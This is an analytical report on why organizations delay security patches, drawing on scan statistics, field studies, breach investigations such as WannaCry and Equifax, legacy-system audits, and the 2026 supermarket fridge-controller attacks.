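Suppose a company learns of eleven flaws on the same day and checks on them after 180 days. It has fixed seven, after 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 days, and four are still open. The median time to fix is 30 days if only the seven fixed flaws are counted, but 60 days if all eleven are, because the sixth-fastest fix is then the middle one.

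Now suppose that the company gets worse and never fixes the two flaws that took it 60 and 90 days.

| | Fixed | Still open | Median of fixed flaws | Median of all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 7 | 4 | 30 days | 60 days |
| Second case | 5 | 6 | 20 days | More than 180 days |

The company has left more flaws open, yet its reported median time to fix has fallen from 30 days to 20. If a contractor then fixed all six old flaws on day 200, the reported median would jump to 200 days. A manager whose bonus depended on a low median would therefore have an incentive to leave the old flaws open.

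Verizon's median of 43 days very likely describes only the minority of KEV vulnerabilities that organizations fixed, while most of the rest took longer or remained open. With only 26 percent fully fixed, the median for all of them cannot be 43 days unless most of the unfixed ones had turned up in the last few weeks. The rise in the median from 32 to 43 days is also hard to interpret by itself, because each year's median covers a different share of the vulnerabilities. The fall in the share fully fixed, from 38 to 26 percent, is clearer evidence that patching got worse.

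Statisticians have a standard method for data like this, called survival analysis because doctors use it to estimate how long patients live. It keeps every flaw in the calculation for as long as somebody was watching it:

share still open = (1 − fixed₁ ÷ open₁) × (1 − fixed₂ ÷ open₂) × …

Each bracket covers one period, such as a month. "Open" is the number of flaws that were open at the start of the period and that the analyst could follow until its end. Suppose a company has 100 flaws and fixes 20 in the first month. Of the 80 left, 30 are so recent that their second month hasn't happened yet. The company fixes 10 of the other 50 in the second month. The share still open after two months is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. Dividing the 30 fixes by all 100 flaws would put the open share at 70 percent, which is too high because it treats the recent flaws as if they had gone two months without a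 fix.

Abbasi describes a curve of this kind for KEV vulnerabilities. For 2025, 35 percent of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the vulnerability, up from 27 percent for 2024. About 9 percent, or 47 million, had no prospect of being closed soon, which the nine-day median does not show.

Security companies know in general terms that averages alone can mislead. *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (2026), part of a line of work that warns against reporting only averages, lists skewed data, long tails, incomplete observation and differing definitions of "closed" among the known pitfalls.

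### When the clock starts and who is looking

Verizon and Qualys start counting when a scanner detects the flaw, while Moody's starts at public disclosure, so only Moody's figure includes any delay in scanning. Qualys's survival curve starts later still, when CISA adds the vulnerability to the KEV catalog.

Counting from the catalog listing can hide a long delay. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, compared dates for 1,732 vulnerabilities in the catalog and found a median of 242 days between publication and listing. The gap was more than a year for 45 percent of them, while 13 percent were listed on or before the day of publication. If a company patches a flaw a week after its listing, a survival curve that starts at listing shows seven days, although the fix may have been available for eight months.

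Heaton's median overstates the current wait before listing, because CISA opened the catalog in November 2021 and filled it with vulnerabilities that were already years old. Qualys's data suggest a much shorter wait, because organizations had patched only 12 percent of the 2025 instances before the listing. That figure should have been far higher if the patches had typically been out for eight months.

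When the clock starts also affects the comparison between Moody's two medians. Companies patched exploited vulnerabilities only 20 days sooner than others, although the danger from them is many times greater. That gap doesn't show whether companies weigh the danger, because many could not have known that attackers were using a flaw until it was listed, partway through the 87 days. Depending on when the listing came, companies that react to a listing and companies that hardly react could both produce a 20-day gap. Measuring from the listing would settle this only if the analyst could also measure how fast the same companies patched comparable flaws that were never listed.

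The results also depend on whose machines are measured. Bitsight can see a company's web servers and firewalls but not the laptops behind them. Qualys sees both, but only at organizations that pay for a scanner, which probably care more than average about patching. The median also depends on which vulnerabilities are counted. An earlier Moody's analysis, covered in SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*, found a median of about 59 days for flaws used in ransomware attacks, at companies whose debt Moody's rates. Flaws seem to stay open longer in software that companies write themselves. Cyentia's *2026 State of Software Security*, produced with the code-scanning company Veracode, found that 82 percent of organizations have known flaws more than a year old.

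Security software installed on a computer can record things that an outside scan would miss. In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues used records from Symantec's security software on 8.4 million computers to track 1,593 vulnerabilities disclosed between 2008 and 2012 in ten Windows programs, such as browsers and document readers. In the typical case, at most 14 percent of the vulnerable computers had the patch when an exploit was released. Programs that updated themselves got patched faster, and so did computers belonging to security analysts.

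They also found that a computer could remain vulnerable after its user installed a patch. Adobe's Flash player, for example, came both as a browser plug-in and inside Adobe Reader. A user who updated only the plug-in still had the old code in Reader, and an attacker could reach it by sending a PDF file. For 80 vulnerabilities in code that two programs shared, the two patches came out up to 118 days apart, with a median of 11 days. Owners of such computers typically believed they had fixed the flaw, and a scanner that checked only the main program would have reported it as fixed.

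### Snapshots overcount old flaws

Some studies report the age of open flaws instead of a median. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that when the security company Detectify scanned 1,293 firms, 86 to 97 percent of the open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old. KYND, which analyzes cyber risk for insurers, studied over 2,000 large organizations, some of them from the main British and American share indexes. Attackers were already using vulnerabilities that 11 percent of these organizations had left open, and 88 percent of that group had been exposed for at least six months although a fix existed (SecurityBrief UK, *KYND*, 2026).

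These numbers make patching look rarer than it is, because a scan on a given day is much more likely to catch a flaw that stays open for a year than one that stays open for a week. Suppose a firm gets ten new flaws a year, fixes nine of them after 10 days each and the tenth after 365 days. The nine add up to 90 days of exposure and the tenth to 365, so on an average day about 80 percent of the open flaws that scanners find are long-lived, even though the firm fixes nine out of ten promptly.

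In KYND's study the 88 percent applies only to the exposed firms, so about one large firm in ten had a dangerous flaw open for six months or more. KYND found no such exposure at the other nine in ten or so. Andy Thomas, KYND's chief executive, says that the same slow firms remain exposed over time, which agrees with the Apache study. Those are the firms that matter to an attacker, and the median for the others is irrelevant.

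### Do large companies patch less?

Chainguard, which sells software with known flaws already removed, surveyed 1,300 security leaders. Of those at companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue, 66 percent said their organization at least sometimes knowingly leaves high or critical vulnerabilities unpatched, compared with 27 percent at companies with less than $250 million (The IT Nerd, *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched*, 2026). Several outlets covered the survey in October 2026, including Poireault (2026) in *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched*.

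The difference could arise even if large companies were as careful as small ones. A company with $1 billion in revenue is at least four times the size of one with $250 million. If it behaved like four independent small companies, each with a 27 percent chance of leaving a serious flaw open on purpose, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.73⁴, or 72 percent, slightly more than the survey found. The word "sometimes" adds to this effect, because a company that accepts one flaw a year gives the same answer as one that accepts hundreds.

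Moody's similarly found that companies with more than 10,000 employees have significantly more unpatched KEV vulnerabilities simply because they have so many systems, according to SecureWorld's *The Vulnerability Velocity*. The survey's use of the word "knowingly" also makes small companies look better, because some have no one to notice the flaw. Still, the survey shows that deliberately leaving vulnerabilities open is common. About two-thirds of the security leaders at the largest companies admit to it, which rules out ignorance as the main reason there. The reasons they gave, such as disruption to operations, are similar to those that patching staff have given researchers directly.

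### A faster inflow

Microsoft's monthly patch releases set records in 2026. Selden (2026), in *The patch tsunami is here, and it's not someone else's problem*, reports that Microsoft fixed 1,413 vulnerabilities in October, more than in any previous full year, and 1,093 in November. Selden also cites a count by Google's threat researchers that shows disclosures from all sources rising from 5,045 in January to 10,477 in July. Ward (2026), in *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it*, shows new entries in the US national vulnerability database peaking at 5,461 in the week of October 12.

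Apache's record shows part of what is driving the increase. Apache had 158 vulnerabilities in the eighteen years of the server study, or about nine a year. In May 2026, webhosting.today (2026) reported a release that fixed 11, and Daily Security Review's *Apache HTTP Server 2.4.68 Patches 13 CVEs Including HTTP/2 DoS* describes another on June 8 that fixed 13. Apache's official list of flaws names the finder of each. A scanner run by Anthropic, the AI company, was the first to find one flaw on the list, on October 26. Researchers at Google reported the same flaw eight days later, and Apache fixed it on November 11. These credits are better evidence of AI's part than the timing of the overall increase, though they cover one program and don't give AI's share of the total. Google's report also suggests that an attacker with similar tools might have found the flaw at about the same time.

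Work grows more slowly than the number of vulnerabilities. Microsoft combines most of a month's Windows fixes into one cumulative update, so a machine that needed one installation for 100 flaws still needs one for 1,000. The 13 Apache flaws of June also required a single upgrade. The extra work falls on people who assess each flaw separately, and on testers, since a bigger update changes more code. Bigger updates may also take longer to be installed, since the server study found that organizations were slower to install releases that bundled additional minor fixes. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found at Microsoft that attackers concentrate on a small subset of vulnerabilities, so the danger doesn't rise in proportion either.

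Qualys customers had 527 million instances of KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, up from 296 million a year earlier and 69 million at the start of the four-year series. Abbasi concludes that the capacity to patch has reached a limit that more spending on staff, tools or process cannot raise. Verizon suggested more cautiously that the data may show a "speed of light", or maximum speed, for any process that depends on human review and approval.

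The same figures make a ceiling look doubtful. With 27 percent of instances still open after 28 days in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, organizations closed about 216 million instances within 28 days in 2024 and 343 million in 2025. That is a 59 percent increase, while the load grew by 78 percent. Organizations fell behind, but if they had been at a physical limit set only by a shortage of labor, the number of fixes would probably have stayed roughly flat unless they had hired or automated heavily in the meantime. Some of the growth may also come from Qualys scanning more machines. Qualys sells the automated patching that Abbasi recommends as the remedy, which is another reason to treat the ceiling with caution.

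All of these large data sets predate the surge of 2026. Verizon's data year ended in October 2025, and Moody's warns that patching times may have changed since its February data. One small study, *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026), spans the surge. It describes outside scans of French shipping and port organizations in March and again in mid-November. In the 123 organizations scanned both times, 42 of 79 critical or high-severity findings had disappeared after eight months and 18 new ones had appeared, so the total fell from 79 to 55 while disclosures were doubling. Many of the findings were open ports or expiring certificates rather than vulnerabilities with a CVE number, and the two scans were not quite identical, so the study is weak evidence that any organization escaped the effects of the surge. As in the older measurements, about half of the serious problems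 were still there eight months later.

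## Field studies of why patches are delayed inside organizations

Outside measurements cannot tell the causes of delay apart, so researchers have also read organizations' internal records and questioned the people who install patches.

### A hospital system's patching tracker

The most detailed study, by Dissanayake and colleagues, examined an Australian state health agency and the American contractor that patched its 1,500 servers. The agency's three main teams each kept a "patching tracker", a spreadsheet listing every task, who was responsible, when it was raised and what had happened since. The researchers analyzed the entries from October 2016 to May 2021. They also sat in on 66 of the fortnightly meetings where staff from both organizations went through the trackers.

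The trackers held 268 tasks, of which 232 were closed. The researchers compared the time each closed task had taken with the agency's own deadline for that kind of work, such as one week for testing. They found 132 late and 57 on time. They excluded the other 43 for reasons such as being a duplicate, having no end date or being unrelated to patching. Late tasks made up 57 percent of all closed tasks, but 70 percent of those the researchers could judge.

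Neither figure is the share of patches that were installed late, because many of the tasks were jobs like moving a patch window, investigating a failed installation or rewriting a procedure. The study left out 36 tasks that were still open, because a delay can't be calculated without an end date. This probably removed some of the longest delays, much as Verizon's median leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed.

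Most delays had several causes. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded 417 reasons for the 132 tasks, an average of just over three per task, and sorted them into nine groups.

| Reason | Share of the 417 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of coordination | 24.9% | Missed emails, unclear responsibilities, hospitals slow to agree to a restart |
| Late inputs | 16.8% | Scan reports, server details or vendor fixes that arrived late |
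| Complexity of patches | 13.7% | Patches that were faulty, or that conflicted with old software |
| Need for human expertise | 13.4% | Troubleshooting, manual installation on critical machines |
| Lack of capacity | 9.6% | Staff overloaded or on leave, slow networks |
| Organizational rules and calendars | 7.4% | Management approval, holidays, periods when nobody may change a system |
| Limits on downtime | 6.0% | Services that could not stop for a restart |
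| Limitations of tools | 4.6% | Scanners that missed vulnerabilities, installers that skipped patches |
| Poor planning and execution | 3.6% | Patch windows that were too short, forgotten restarts |

Coordination made up 24.9 percent of the reasons for delay, not of the delayed tasks. If the researchers counted each reason at most once per task, coordination contributed to about 104 of the 132 late tasks, or nearly 80 percent.

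The category is also very broad. It includes delays by hospitals that were slow to approve a restart, which Dissanayake and colleagues describe as a dominant cause of delay from outside the two organizations. A hospital that puts off approval because it fears an outage is worried about downtime, so the 6 percent figure for downtime probably understates its importance. Even so, coordination delays came more often from inside the agency and the contractor than from hospitals or vendors. An executive at the agency was not surprised, and told the researchers that the teams had trouble communicating in almost every part of the process.

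Deployment accounted for 54 percent of the delays, and testing and the checks after installation accounted for 15 percent each. Delays were longest in the earlier stages, averaging 3.6 months in testing and in the scanning and ranking of vulnerabilities. The monthly schedule lengthened some delays, because engineers with a possible fix for a failed installation might have to wait weeks to try it in the next round.

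When the researchers presented these results, the staff agreed with them and added details. Some systems had no test environment, so engineers tested patches on machines already in use. One participant said they always phoned the ambulance service before patching its system, even after getting approval, in case the restart interrupted an operation.

### Three entries from the tracker

In October 2019 the team responsible for electronic medical records saw that one hospital's patching, planned for November 27, fell inside a change freeze, a period when an organization forbids changes to its systems. The freeze ran from November 15 to December 3, and Microsoft's November patches were due on November 12. The contractor moved the work to a special window after the freeze. Its engineers were spending 15 to 20 hours a month redoing schedules whenever patching moved off the standard dates. According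 to a related entry, the teams then canceled the December round and used the first week of December for November's patches, "to keep compliance up". Microsoft's December 10 patches presumably had to wait until January.

The second case began in May 2019, when an engineer noticed that one server's patch window, from midnight to 3 a.m., coincided with a full backup that slowed the patching. The engineer suggested moving the window to between 6 and 9 a.m., but the change needed approval from the people whose work depended on the server. Five weeks later, the tracker recorded that they had not replied.

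The third concerned servers that still ran Internet Explorer 7 and 8. The contractor pointed this out in June 2018, and the agency's deadline was one week. In September the agency had not yet approved a price quote for the upgrade. In mid-October somebody still had to confirm that the agency had approved it, and the contractor had not yet supplied a list of the affected servers. The task closed on May 23, 2019, almost 11 months after it began.

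### Fear of breaking something

One group of hospitals may be unusual, but other studies have covered more organizations in less depth. In *Keepers of the Machines*, Li, Rogers and colleagues (2019) surveyed 102 system administrators in the United States and interviewed 17. Of the 98 who answered a question about faulty updates, 96 had encountered one. Problems were infrequent for 54 of them, but 36 had problems every few rounds of updating and six had them in most rounds. One interviewee had stopped updating production machines, the ones that do the organization's real work, because the updates had become more trouble than they were worth.

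Of the 102 administrators, 83 tested updates in some way before installing them on every machine. The most common method, which 43 used, was to start with a few less important machines, as NIST's guide suggests. One administrator let updates run for more than a month before installing them on more machines. Li and colleagues point out that administrators often update production machines last, although outsiders can often reach these machines. Updating in stages can therefore leave the most exposed servers vulnerable for longest.

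When an update broke something, 48 administrators uninstalled it and 35 went back to an earlier copy of the software or system. Only 15 tried to keep the update and work around the problem. Uninstalling a security update brings back the vulnerability it fixed.

Tiefenau, Häring and colleagues (2020), in *Security, Availability, and Multiple Information Sources*, interviewed seven administrators at companies with offices in Germany and then surveyed 67, most of them in Europe. Stability concerns had been an obstacle to installing updates for 91 percent, and downtime for 88 percent. These percentages include everyone who did not answer "never", and only 24 of the 67 chose one of the top two points on the five-point scale for how often downtime got in the way. More than half agreed that problems after an update were only a minor concern because they were rare.

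All but one of the 67 survey respondents agreed that installing security updates promptly is important. People who volunteer for a survey about updates may care about them more than most, but the answers suggest that persuading administrators of the value of patching would achieve little.

One of the German interviewees was an administrator whose organization used Solaris, an operating system for servers. Version 10 needed long outages for updates, while version 11 could install them with almost no interruption and made them easy to undo. After upgrading to version 11, the organization went from updating three times a year to updating once a week. This is one person's account, and other things may have changed at the same time. Still, it is better evidence of what delayed patching than a list of complaints, because patching sped up after the obstacle was removed. At that organization, the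 obstacle seems to have been downtime and the difficulty of reversing a bad update, rather than a shortage of staff.

### Letting others find the faults

Administrators who are unsure about a patch often wait to hear how it went for others. Jenkins, Kalligeros and colleagues, in *Anyone Else Seeing this Error?* (2020), studied a mailing list on which administrators discuss patches, most of them Microsoft's. Of the 356 messages that opened a discussion between March and July 2018, 40.8 percent were about errors and troubleshooting, and 21.3 percent were about what a patch did or which patches to install first. A typical sender described which servers had failed, gave Microsoft's number for the update and asked whether anyone else had seen the problem.

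People write to such a list when something has gone wrong, so the 40.8 percent doesn't measure how often patches fail. It does show that administrators get help from one another that vendors don't provide. Reports of the same fault built up on the list until Microsoft acknowledged it and suggested a workaround, which members then passed on. *To Patch, or not To Patch? That is the Question* (2023) follows two Microsoft patches with no known problems at release. Administrators' reports revealed faults in both, and Microsoft issued several corrections and changed its official advice.

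Jenkins and colleagues also describe a drawback of combining many fixes in one update, as Microsoft has done since Windows 10. Administrators could once reject a faulty patch and install the others. Now a single bad change, such as one that disables a server's network card, can delay every fix in the bundle.

Waiting for other people's reports especially helps the many administrators who cannot test patches properly themselves. *Not as easy as just update* (2024) reports a 2021 survey of 220 administrators, which found that dedicated test systems were less common than earlier research had assumed. Many administrators instead tried a patch on a couple of machines or installed it in stages.

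Most respondents to the same survey did not regularly estimate the cost of patching or the danger of not patching, which economic models assume organizations weigh against each other. Of the respondents, 68 percent never or only sometimes carried out a formal risk assessment when ranking patches, and 66 percent never or only sometimes calculated the likely downtime. About 54 percent followed a patching policy most of the time or always, so many decisions were in effect made when the policy was written. Administrators may still weigh the risks informally.

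### Who has the power to delay

Some of the administrators whom Li and colleagues studied could update whenever they liked, including one responsible for 1,800 machines. Others needed management's approval. One expected to be fired for installing updates before convincing management, and another blamed most delays on managers who did not approve the work. Some asked for approval only for the most severe updates and skipped the others to avoid the trouble of asking. A slow approval process therefore causes delays that do not appear in records of refused requests.

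Administrators also have personal reasons for caution. One of the German administrators told Tiefenau and colleagues that "you look like an idiot" if you break a server that programmers rely on. In the American survey, 56 of the 102 administrators had learned from user or client complaints that an update was faulty. Users notice an outage but not an attack that a patch prevented, so an administrator is more likely to be blamed for patching than praised for it.

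Nurse reviewed academic and industry literature on patching in early 2025 and found many of the same obstacles, such as too few staff, faulty patches and unreliable tools. The review also lists the belief that nobody will exploit the flaw. This reason depends more directly on the cost of an attack than any other in these studies. Nurse also describes pressure to patch from regulators, insurers and customers' contracts, but found little data on whether government orders to patch had changed behavior.

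### A survey with a sponsor

*Over 80% of Organizations that Miss 24-Hour Patch Window Report Security Incidents* (2026), from the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, reports the results of a much larger survey from January 2026. The survey had 902 respondents, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey* (2026). Only 9 percent said their organizations fixed critical or high-severity vulnerabilities in live applications within 24 hours. Of these, 77 percent reported a security incident involving a known vulnerability, compared with 97 percent of those whose organizations took four to seven days.

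The press release presents this as a link between slow patching and incidents but omits the group in between. Cloud Security Alliance's *Proof is the Application Security Bottleneck* (2026), published a month later, gives the missing figure.

| Time to fix | Share of respondents | Reported an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | 9% | 77% |
| 1 to 3 days | 39% | 64% |
| 4 to 7 days | 35% | 97% |

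The group that patched fastest reported more incidents than the group that took up to three days, which would be unexpected if patching speed were the main thing that prevented incidents. Some organizations may have sped up after an incident, and those with good monitoring may both fix flaws sooner and notice more attacks. The survey asked everyone only once, so it cannot show whether the patching speed or the incident came first. It also cannot rule out a third factor, such as having many applications, which could slow down patching and also attract attacks.

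The headline comparison is weaker still. According to the press release, over 80 percent of organizations that missed the 24-hour window had incidents, but so did 77 percent of those that met it. Nine percent of 902 respondents is only about 80, and even in a random sample, a group that small would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A gap of a few points could easily be due to chance.

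The answers also depend on what respondents were willing or able to report. The three groups in the table add up to 83 percent of respondents, all claiming to fix serious flaws within a week. Verizon's median for flaws already under attack was 43 days, and Moody's was 87. The survey covered only applications, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but many respondents may have given their target or their best case. The press release also uses "breached" and "incident" interchangeably. A 97 percent rate in one year is hard to believe for breaches that did serious damage, but plausible if respondents counted every attempted attack that needed attention.

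Miggo Security, which commissioned the survey, sells virtual patching, a way to block attacks on an application without changing its code. This gives the sponsor an interest in which questions the survey asked and which results reached the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false. *Proof is the Application Security Bottleneck* plays down staffing as a constraint, noting that only 4 percent of respondents named staff or skills as their main challenge. But the question was about investigating possible threats in live systems, so the result is weak evidence of whether there are enough people to install patches.

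Respondents' reasons for delay are more useful because they resemble the findings of the independent studies. According to Security Boulevard, 47 percent cited the risk of disrupting an application or the business, 34 percent cited disagreement over whether the vulnerability was relevant or exploitable, 24 percent cited restrictions on making changes, and 20 percent lacked the information to judge the impact.

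Fear of disruption also limits compensating controls. Only 17 percent of the organizations had set their web application firewalls, which filter requests to a website, to block attacks automatically. Many worried about blocking legitimate users. The same fear may therefore lead an organization to leave a flaw both unpatched and unshielded.

### Labor, compatibility or incentives?

Some of the reported reasons belong clearly to one of the three constraints. Others seem to, until one asks what lies behind them.

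| Reported reason | Most obvious constraint | What could lie behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded staff, in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues | Labor | Managers who won't pay for more people or better tools (incentives) |
| Faulty updates, in the survey by Li and colleagues | Compatibility | Too little time to test (labor) |
| Downtime, in the survey by Tiefenau and colleagues | Incentives | Old software that cannot update while running (compatibility) |
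| Disagreement over exploitability, in the survey by the Cloud Security Alliance | Incentives | Nobody free to investigate the flaw (labor) |

One of the American administrators had no time to manage updates because the company refused to buy software that would install them automatically. A manager who saved money this way did not have to do the extra work and might never bear the losses from an attack.

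The hospital study's counts of recorded reasons cannot show whether labor, compatibility or incentives matters most, because the result depends on how the reasons are sorted. The need for expertise and the lack of capacity, both labor problems, make up 23 percent of the reasons. Patch complexity, a compatibility problem, makes up 13.7 percent. Limits on downtime and organizational rules, which fit best under incentives, make up 13.4 percent. Lack of coordination and late inputs together account for another 41.7 percent and could belong to any of the three. Whichever constraint they are assigned to becomes the largest. Labor's share would rise to about 65 percent, for example, and that of incentives to 55 percent.

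The unanswered request to move a patch window could have had several causes. The server's owners may have been too busy to read their email, which would make the delay a labor problem, although the shortage would be of people to approve the work rather than to do it. They may have had no incentive to agree to a restart at 7 a.m., when their own staff might be starting work, because the security team would have to deal with any later attack. Or they may have feared that a patch would break the application, which would make the delay partly a compatibility problem.

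If engineers treated an owner's silence as approval after a week, they could find out whether the owner was merely busy or had an objection. An owner who objected would have to say so, and the engineers could then respond, for example by setting up a second server to keep the service running during the restart. Dissanayake and colleagues describe the team considering a second server in a case where the owners allowed only one restart.

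The hospital could not get its patches until the November change freeze ended on December 3, and extra staff would not have changed that. The delay could still be mistaken for a labor shortage, because the contractor's engineers spent hours on rescheduling.

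## Investigations and audits of legacy systems and accepted risks

After a serious breach, official investigators can demand emails, contracts and testimony that researchers seldom see. The investigators' reports show in unusual detail who knew about a flaw and what kept it from being fixed.

### WannaCry in England's health service

The WannaCry ransomware hit England's National Health Service (NHS) on May 12, 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that the attack disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and other services. NHS England later revised the number to 80. The ransomware locked staff out of their devices at 37 trusts. The other 44 were not infected but still lost services, in some cases because they had shut down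 email as a precaution. NHS England estimated that the attack canceled more than 19,000 appointments.

Almost all the authorities involved knew of the danger before WannaCry. Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS and Government to Blame for WannaCry, Says NAO* reports that the Department of Health and the Cabinet Office wrote to trusts in 2014, telling them to make "robust plans" to move off old software such as Windows XP. NHS Digital, the health service's IT agency, sent critical alerts about the patch in March and April 2017. The National Audit Office found that the Department had been warned about cyberattacks a year before WannaCry but did not formally respond until July 2017, two months after the attack.

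However, the Department had no formal way to find out whether the trusts had followed the alerts. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and failed all of them, but it had no power to make them fix anything.

Most of the machines that WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available for free. Many accounts blame Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014, but XP ran on only about 5 percent of NHS computers. Compatibility was an obstacle for some equipment, such as MRI scanners with XP built in, which the manufacturers maintained and hospital staff could not update.

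The auditors also found that trusts could have kept WannaCry out without patching, by managing their internet-facing firewalls properly. Changing a firewall rule doesn't require restarting hospital computers. If trusts had held back only for fear of breaking medical software, they would have had good reason to use the firewall instead, but the infected trusts had neither patched nor managed their firewalls properly. NHS Digital told the auditors that trusts had not identified cyberattacks as a risk to patients and tended to overestimate how ready they were. This suggests that incentives mattered more than compatibility, although a trust with too few skilled staff might also have neglected both the patch and the firewall.

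### Equifax and the patch nobody installed

Equifax is one of the three large US credit bureaus, which keep records of how people repay their debts. In 2017, attackers broke in through a website where consumers could dispute errors in those records. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, the auditors for the US Congress, traces the breach to a flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications.

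The patch came out on March 7, 2017, and the government's cyber alert team publicized the flaw the next day. Equifax's policy required staff to install critical patches within 48 hours. On March 9 its security staff emailed the alert to several hundred employees, but the mailing list was out of date and the people responsible for patching the dispute website did not get it. A scan a week later failed to find the flaw. Intruders had already probed the site on March 10 and found it vulnerable. They began taking data in May and continued for about 76 days.

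Equifax noticed the attackers in late July, after replacing an expired digital certificate that had kept a monitoring device from inspecting encrypted traffic. By then the attackers had the personal information of at least 145.5 million people. GAO lists the failure to identify the flaw as one of four factors in the breach, along with poor detection, poor separation between databases, and weak data governance. The last two explain the scale of the theft. The attackers reached dozens of other databases from the dispute website, helped by passwords that Equifax had stored unencrypted.

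The patch worked, the company could afford it, and nobody asked to postpone it, so neither a labor shortage nor compatibility problems explain this case well. An extra engineer would have helped only if that engineer knew the site used Struts. The House oversight committee's 2018 report on the breach describes the site as part of a custom-built system dating to the 1970s, which helps explain why its components were hard to track.

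A Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that a 2015 internal audit at Equifax had found more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities left unfixed for over 90 days. The company never carried out a follow-up audit. Nobody had decided to leave this flaw open, but for two years managers had knowingly tolerated a poor patching process that was likely to miss such flaws.

### Why legacy systems resist patching

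Legacy systems are the hardest cases because vendors usually stop writing patches when they end support, so there may be no patch to install. The UK government paid Microsoft about £5.5 million for one extra year of Windows XP support for the public sector, and did not renew the deal in 2015. Microsoft released an XP patch for the flaw that WannaCry used, but only the day after the attack began.

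For medical and industrial equipment, a patch may also have to wait until the manufacturer certifies it. The US Food and Drug Administration says it usually doesn't need to review changes that a manufacturer makes only to improve cybersecurity, although people often blame regulators for the delay. The manufacturer still has to write and test the change, and it may prefer to sell new equipment instead.

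Other equipment can also tie an organization to an old system. Danfoss, a Danish maker of refrigeration equipment, sells supervisors, which are boxes that coordinate all the fridges and freezers in a store. Danfoss told Spanish-speaking customers in a notice that the new controllers it sells from 2025 officially work only with its current supervisor, the AK-SM 800A. It offers stores with older models limited configuration files for some products, which they use at their own risk. A shopkeeper who needs one new fridge controller may therefore have to buy a new supervisor too. Similar dependencies on old browsers and applications delayed patches at the Australian health agency.

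Cost also makes legacy systems hard to replace, because an organization has to pay for the new system while still running the old one. The US federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, about 80 percent of it on running and maintaining the systems it already has.

Official counts of legacy systems are incomplete but large. In *Government cyber resilience* (2025), the National Audit Office counted at least 228 legacy systems in UK government departments as of March 2024. The government did not know how vulnerable these systems were to attack, and about half had no fully funded plan for fixing them. The report also found that one in three cybersecurity jobs in government was vacant or filled by temporary staff, which is some of the clearest official evidence of a labor shortage.

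In July 2025, GAO identified the 11 federal legacy systems most in need of modernization. Seven were running with known vulnerabilities, and four had hardware or software that vendors no longer supported. At least three of the seven were therefore still supported, so a lack of vendor support cannot fully explain why known vulnerabilities remained. GAO chose these systems because they were in bad shape, so the proportion with known vulnerabilities cannot be generalized to all federal systems. GAO did not publish a total number of flaws.

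### The supermarket freezers

In the fall of 2026, attackers hacked fridges in European supermarkets, showing what can happen when many small businesses rely on old equipment. A cybersecurity professor explains in *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (Chan, Burrows and Hadjicostis, 2026) that supermarkets connect their fridges to the internet to monitor temperatures, cut energy costs and let technicians fix faults remotely. Many of the fridges' supervisory systems had their login page on the open internet.

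On October 11, 2026, intruders took over refrigeration systems in French supermarkets and set some of them to defrost continuously at 50°C. The Paris prosecutor's office estimated about 700 victims, according to Martin (2026), in *EU cyber law won’t force fixes for fridge controllers*. The chains affected included Carrefour, Intermarché and Leclerc, and estimates put the value of the spoiled food at tens of millions of euros. The French cybersecurity agency named equipment from Danfoss and from the American company Copeland. Its emergency team issued an alert telling owners to disconnect the Danfoss devices or restrict access to them. The alert did not name a CVE, according to IntelFusions' *France warns of mass hacks of Danfoss store controllers* (2026).

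Copeland attributed its part of the attack to a discontinued generation of controllers. Danfoss said that most of its affected devices were either old models that no longer received updates or newer AK-SM 800A models running outdated software, as reported by Poireault (2026), in *France*. Owners of the old models had no patch to install, but Danfoss had fixed one vulnerability in the newer models in March 2025 and two more that August. Danfoss has not said how many victims fell into each group or confirmed how the attackers got in.

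The newer model also shows how hard it is to judge a flaw by itself. Danfoss' *Post-Authentication Vulnerabilities* (2025), the notice about the two August flaws, says that an attacker has to log in before using them. But according to Cooling Post, researchers at the security company Claroty found a hidden login method, based on a "code of the day", that an attacker could abuse. They also found thousands of management pages open to the public. A password therefore offered less protection than a store owner might reasonably have assumed. About a year after the patches, a Claroty researcher combined the March flaw with one of the August flaws to take control of a device, turn off the cooling and falsify the temperature readings.

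### What owners did after the attack

The security company Censys, which scans the internet for connected devices, counted Danfoss control panels before and after. Poireault reports the figures.

| Location | Visible on October 11 | Visible three days later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1,825 | 537 | −71% |
| Other countries | 1,166 | 966 | −17% |

Owners had taken their devices off the internet rather than patching them. The patched and unpatched groups both shrank by about 70 percent, whereas patching would have increased the share of remaining devices running the fixed version. Censys's researchers thought disconnecting was probably the best choice.

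Bitsight's *Supermarket refrigeration cyberattacks* (2026) warns that decoys set up by security researchers inflate scan counts like these. If the decoys stayed online while shops disconnected, the drop among real controllers was larger than 71 percent.

Nearly 1,300 French controllers disappeared from view online in three days. Most of the French devices had been running vulnerable software, even though the first patch was 19 months old. A shortage of technicians or incompatible equipment can't explain why these devices had stayed online, since owners could have disconnected them at any time. Owners acted when the danger became obvious. Some may have reconnected their devices later, because a disconnected fridge can't send a remote alert when it is failing. The three-day emergency therefore doesn't show that devices can stay offline without much difficulty.

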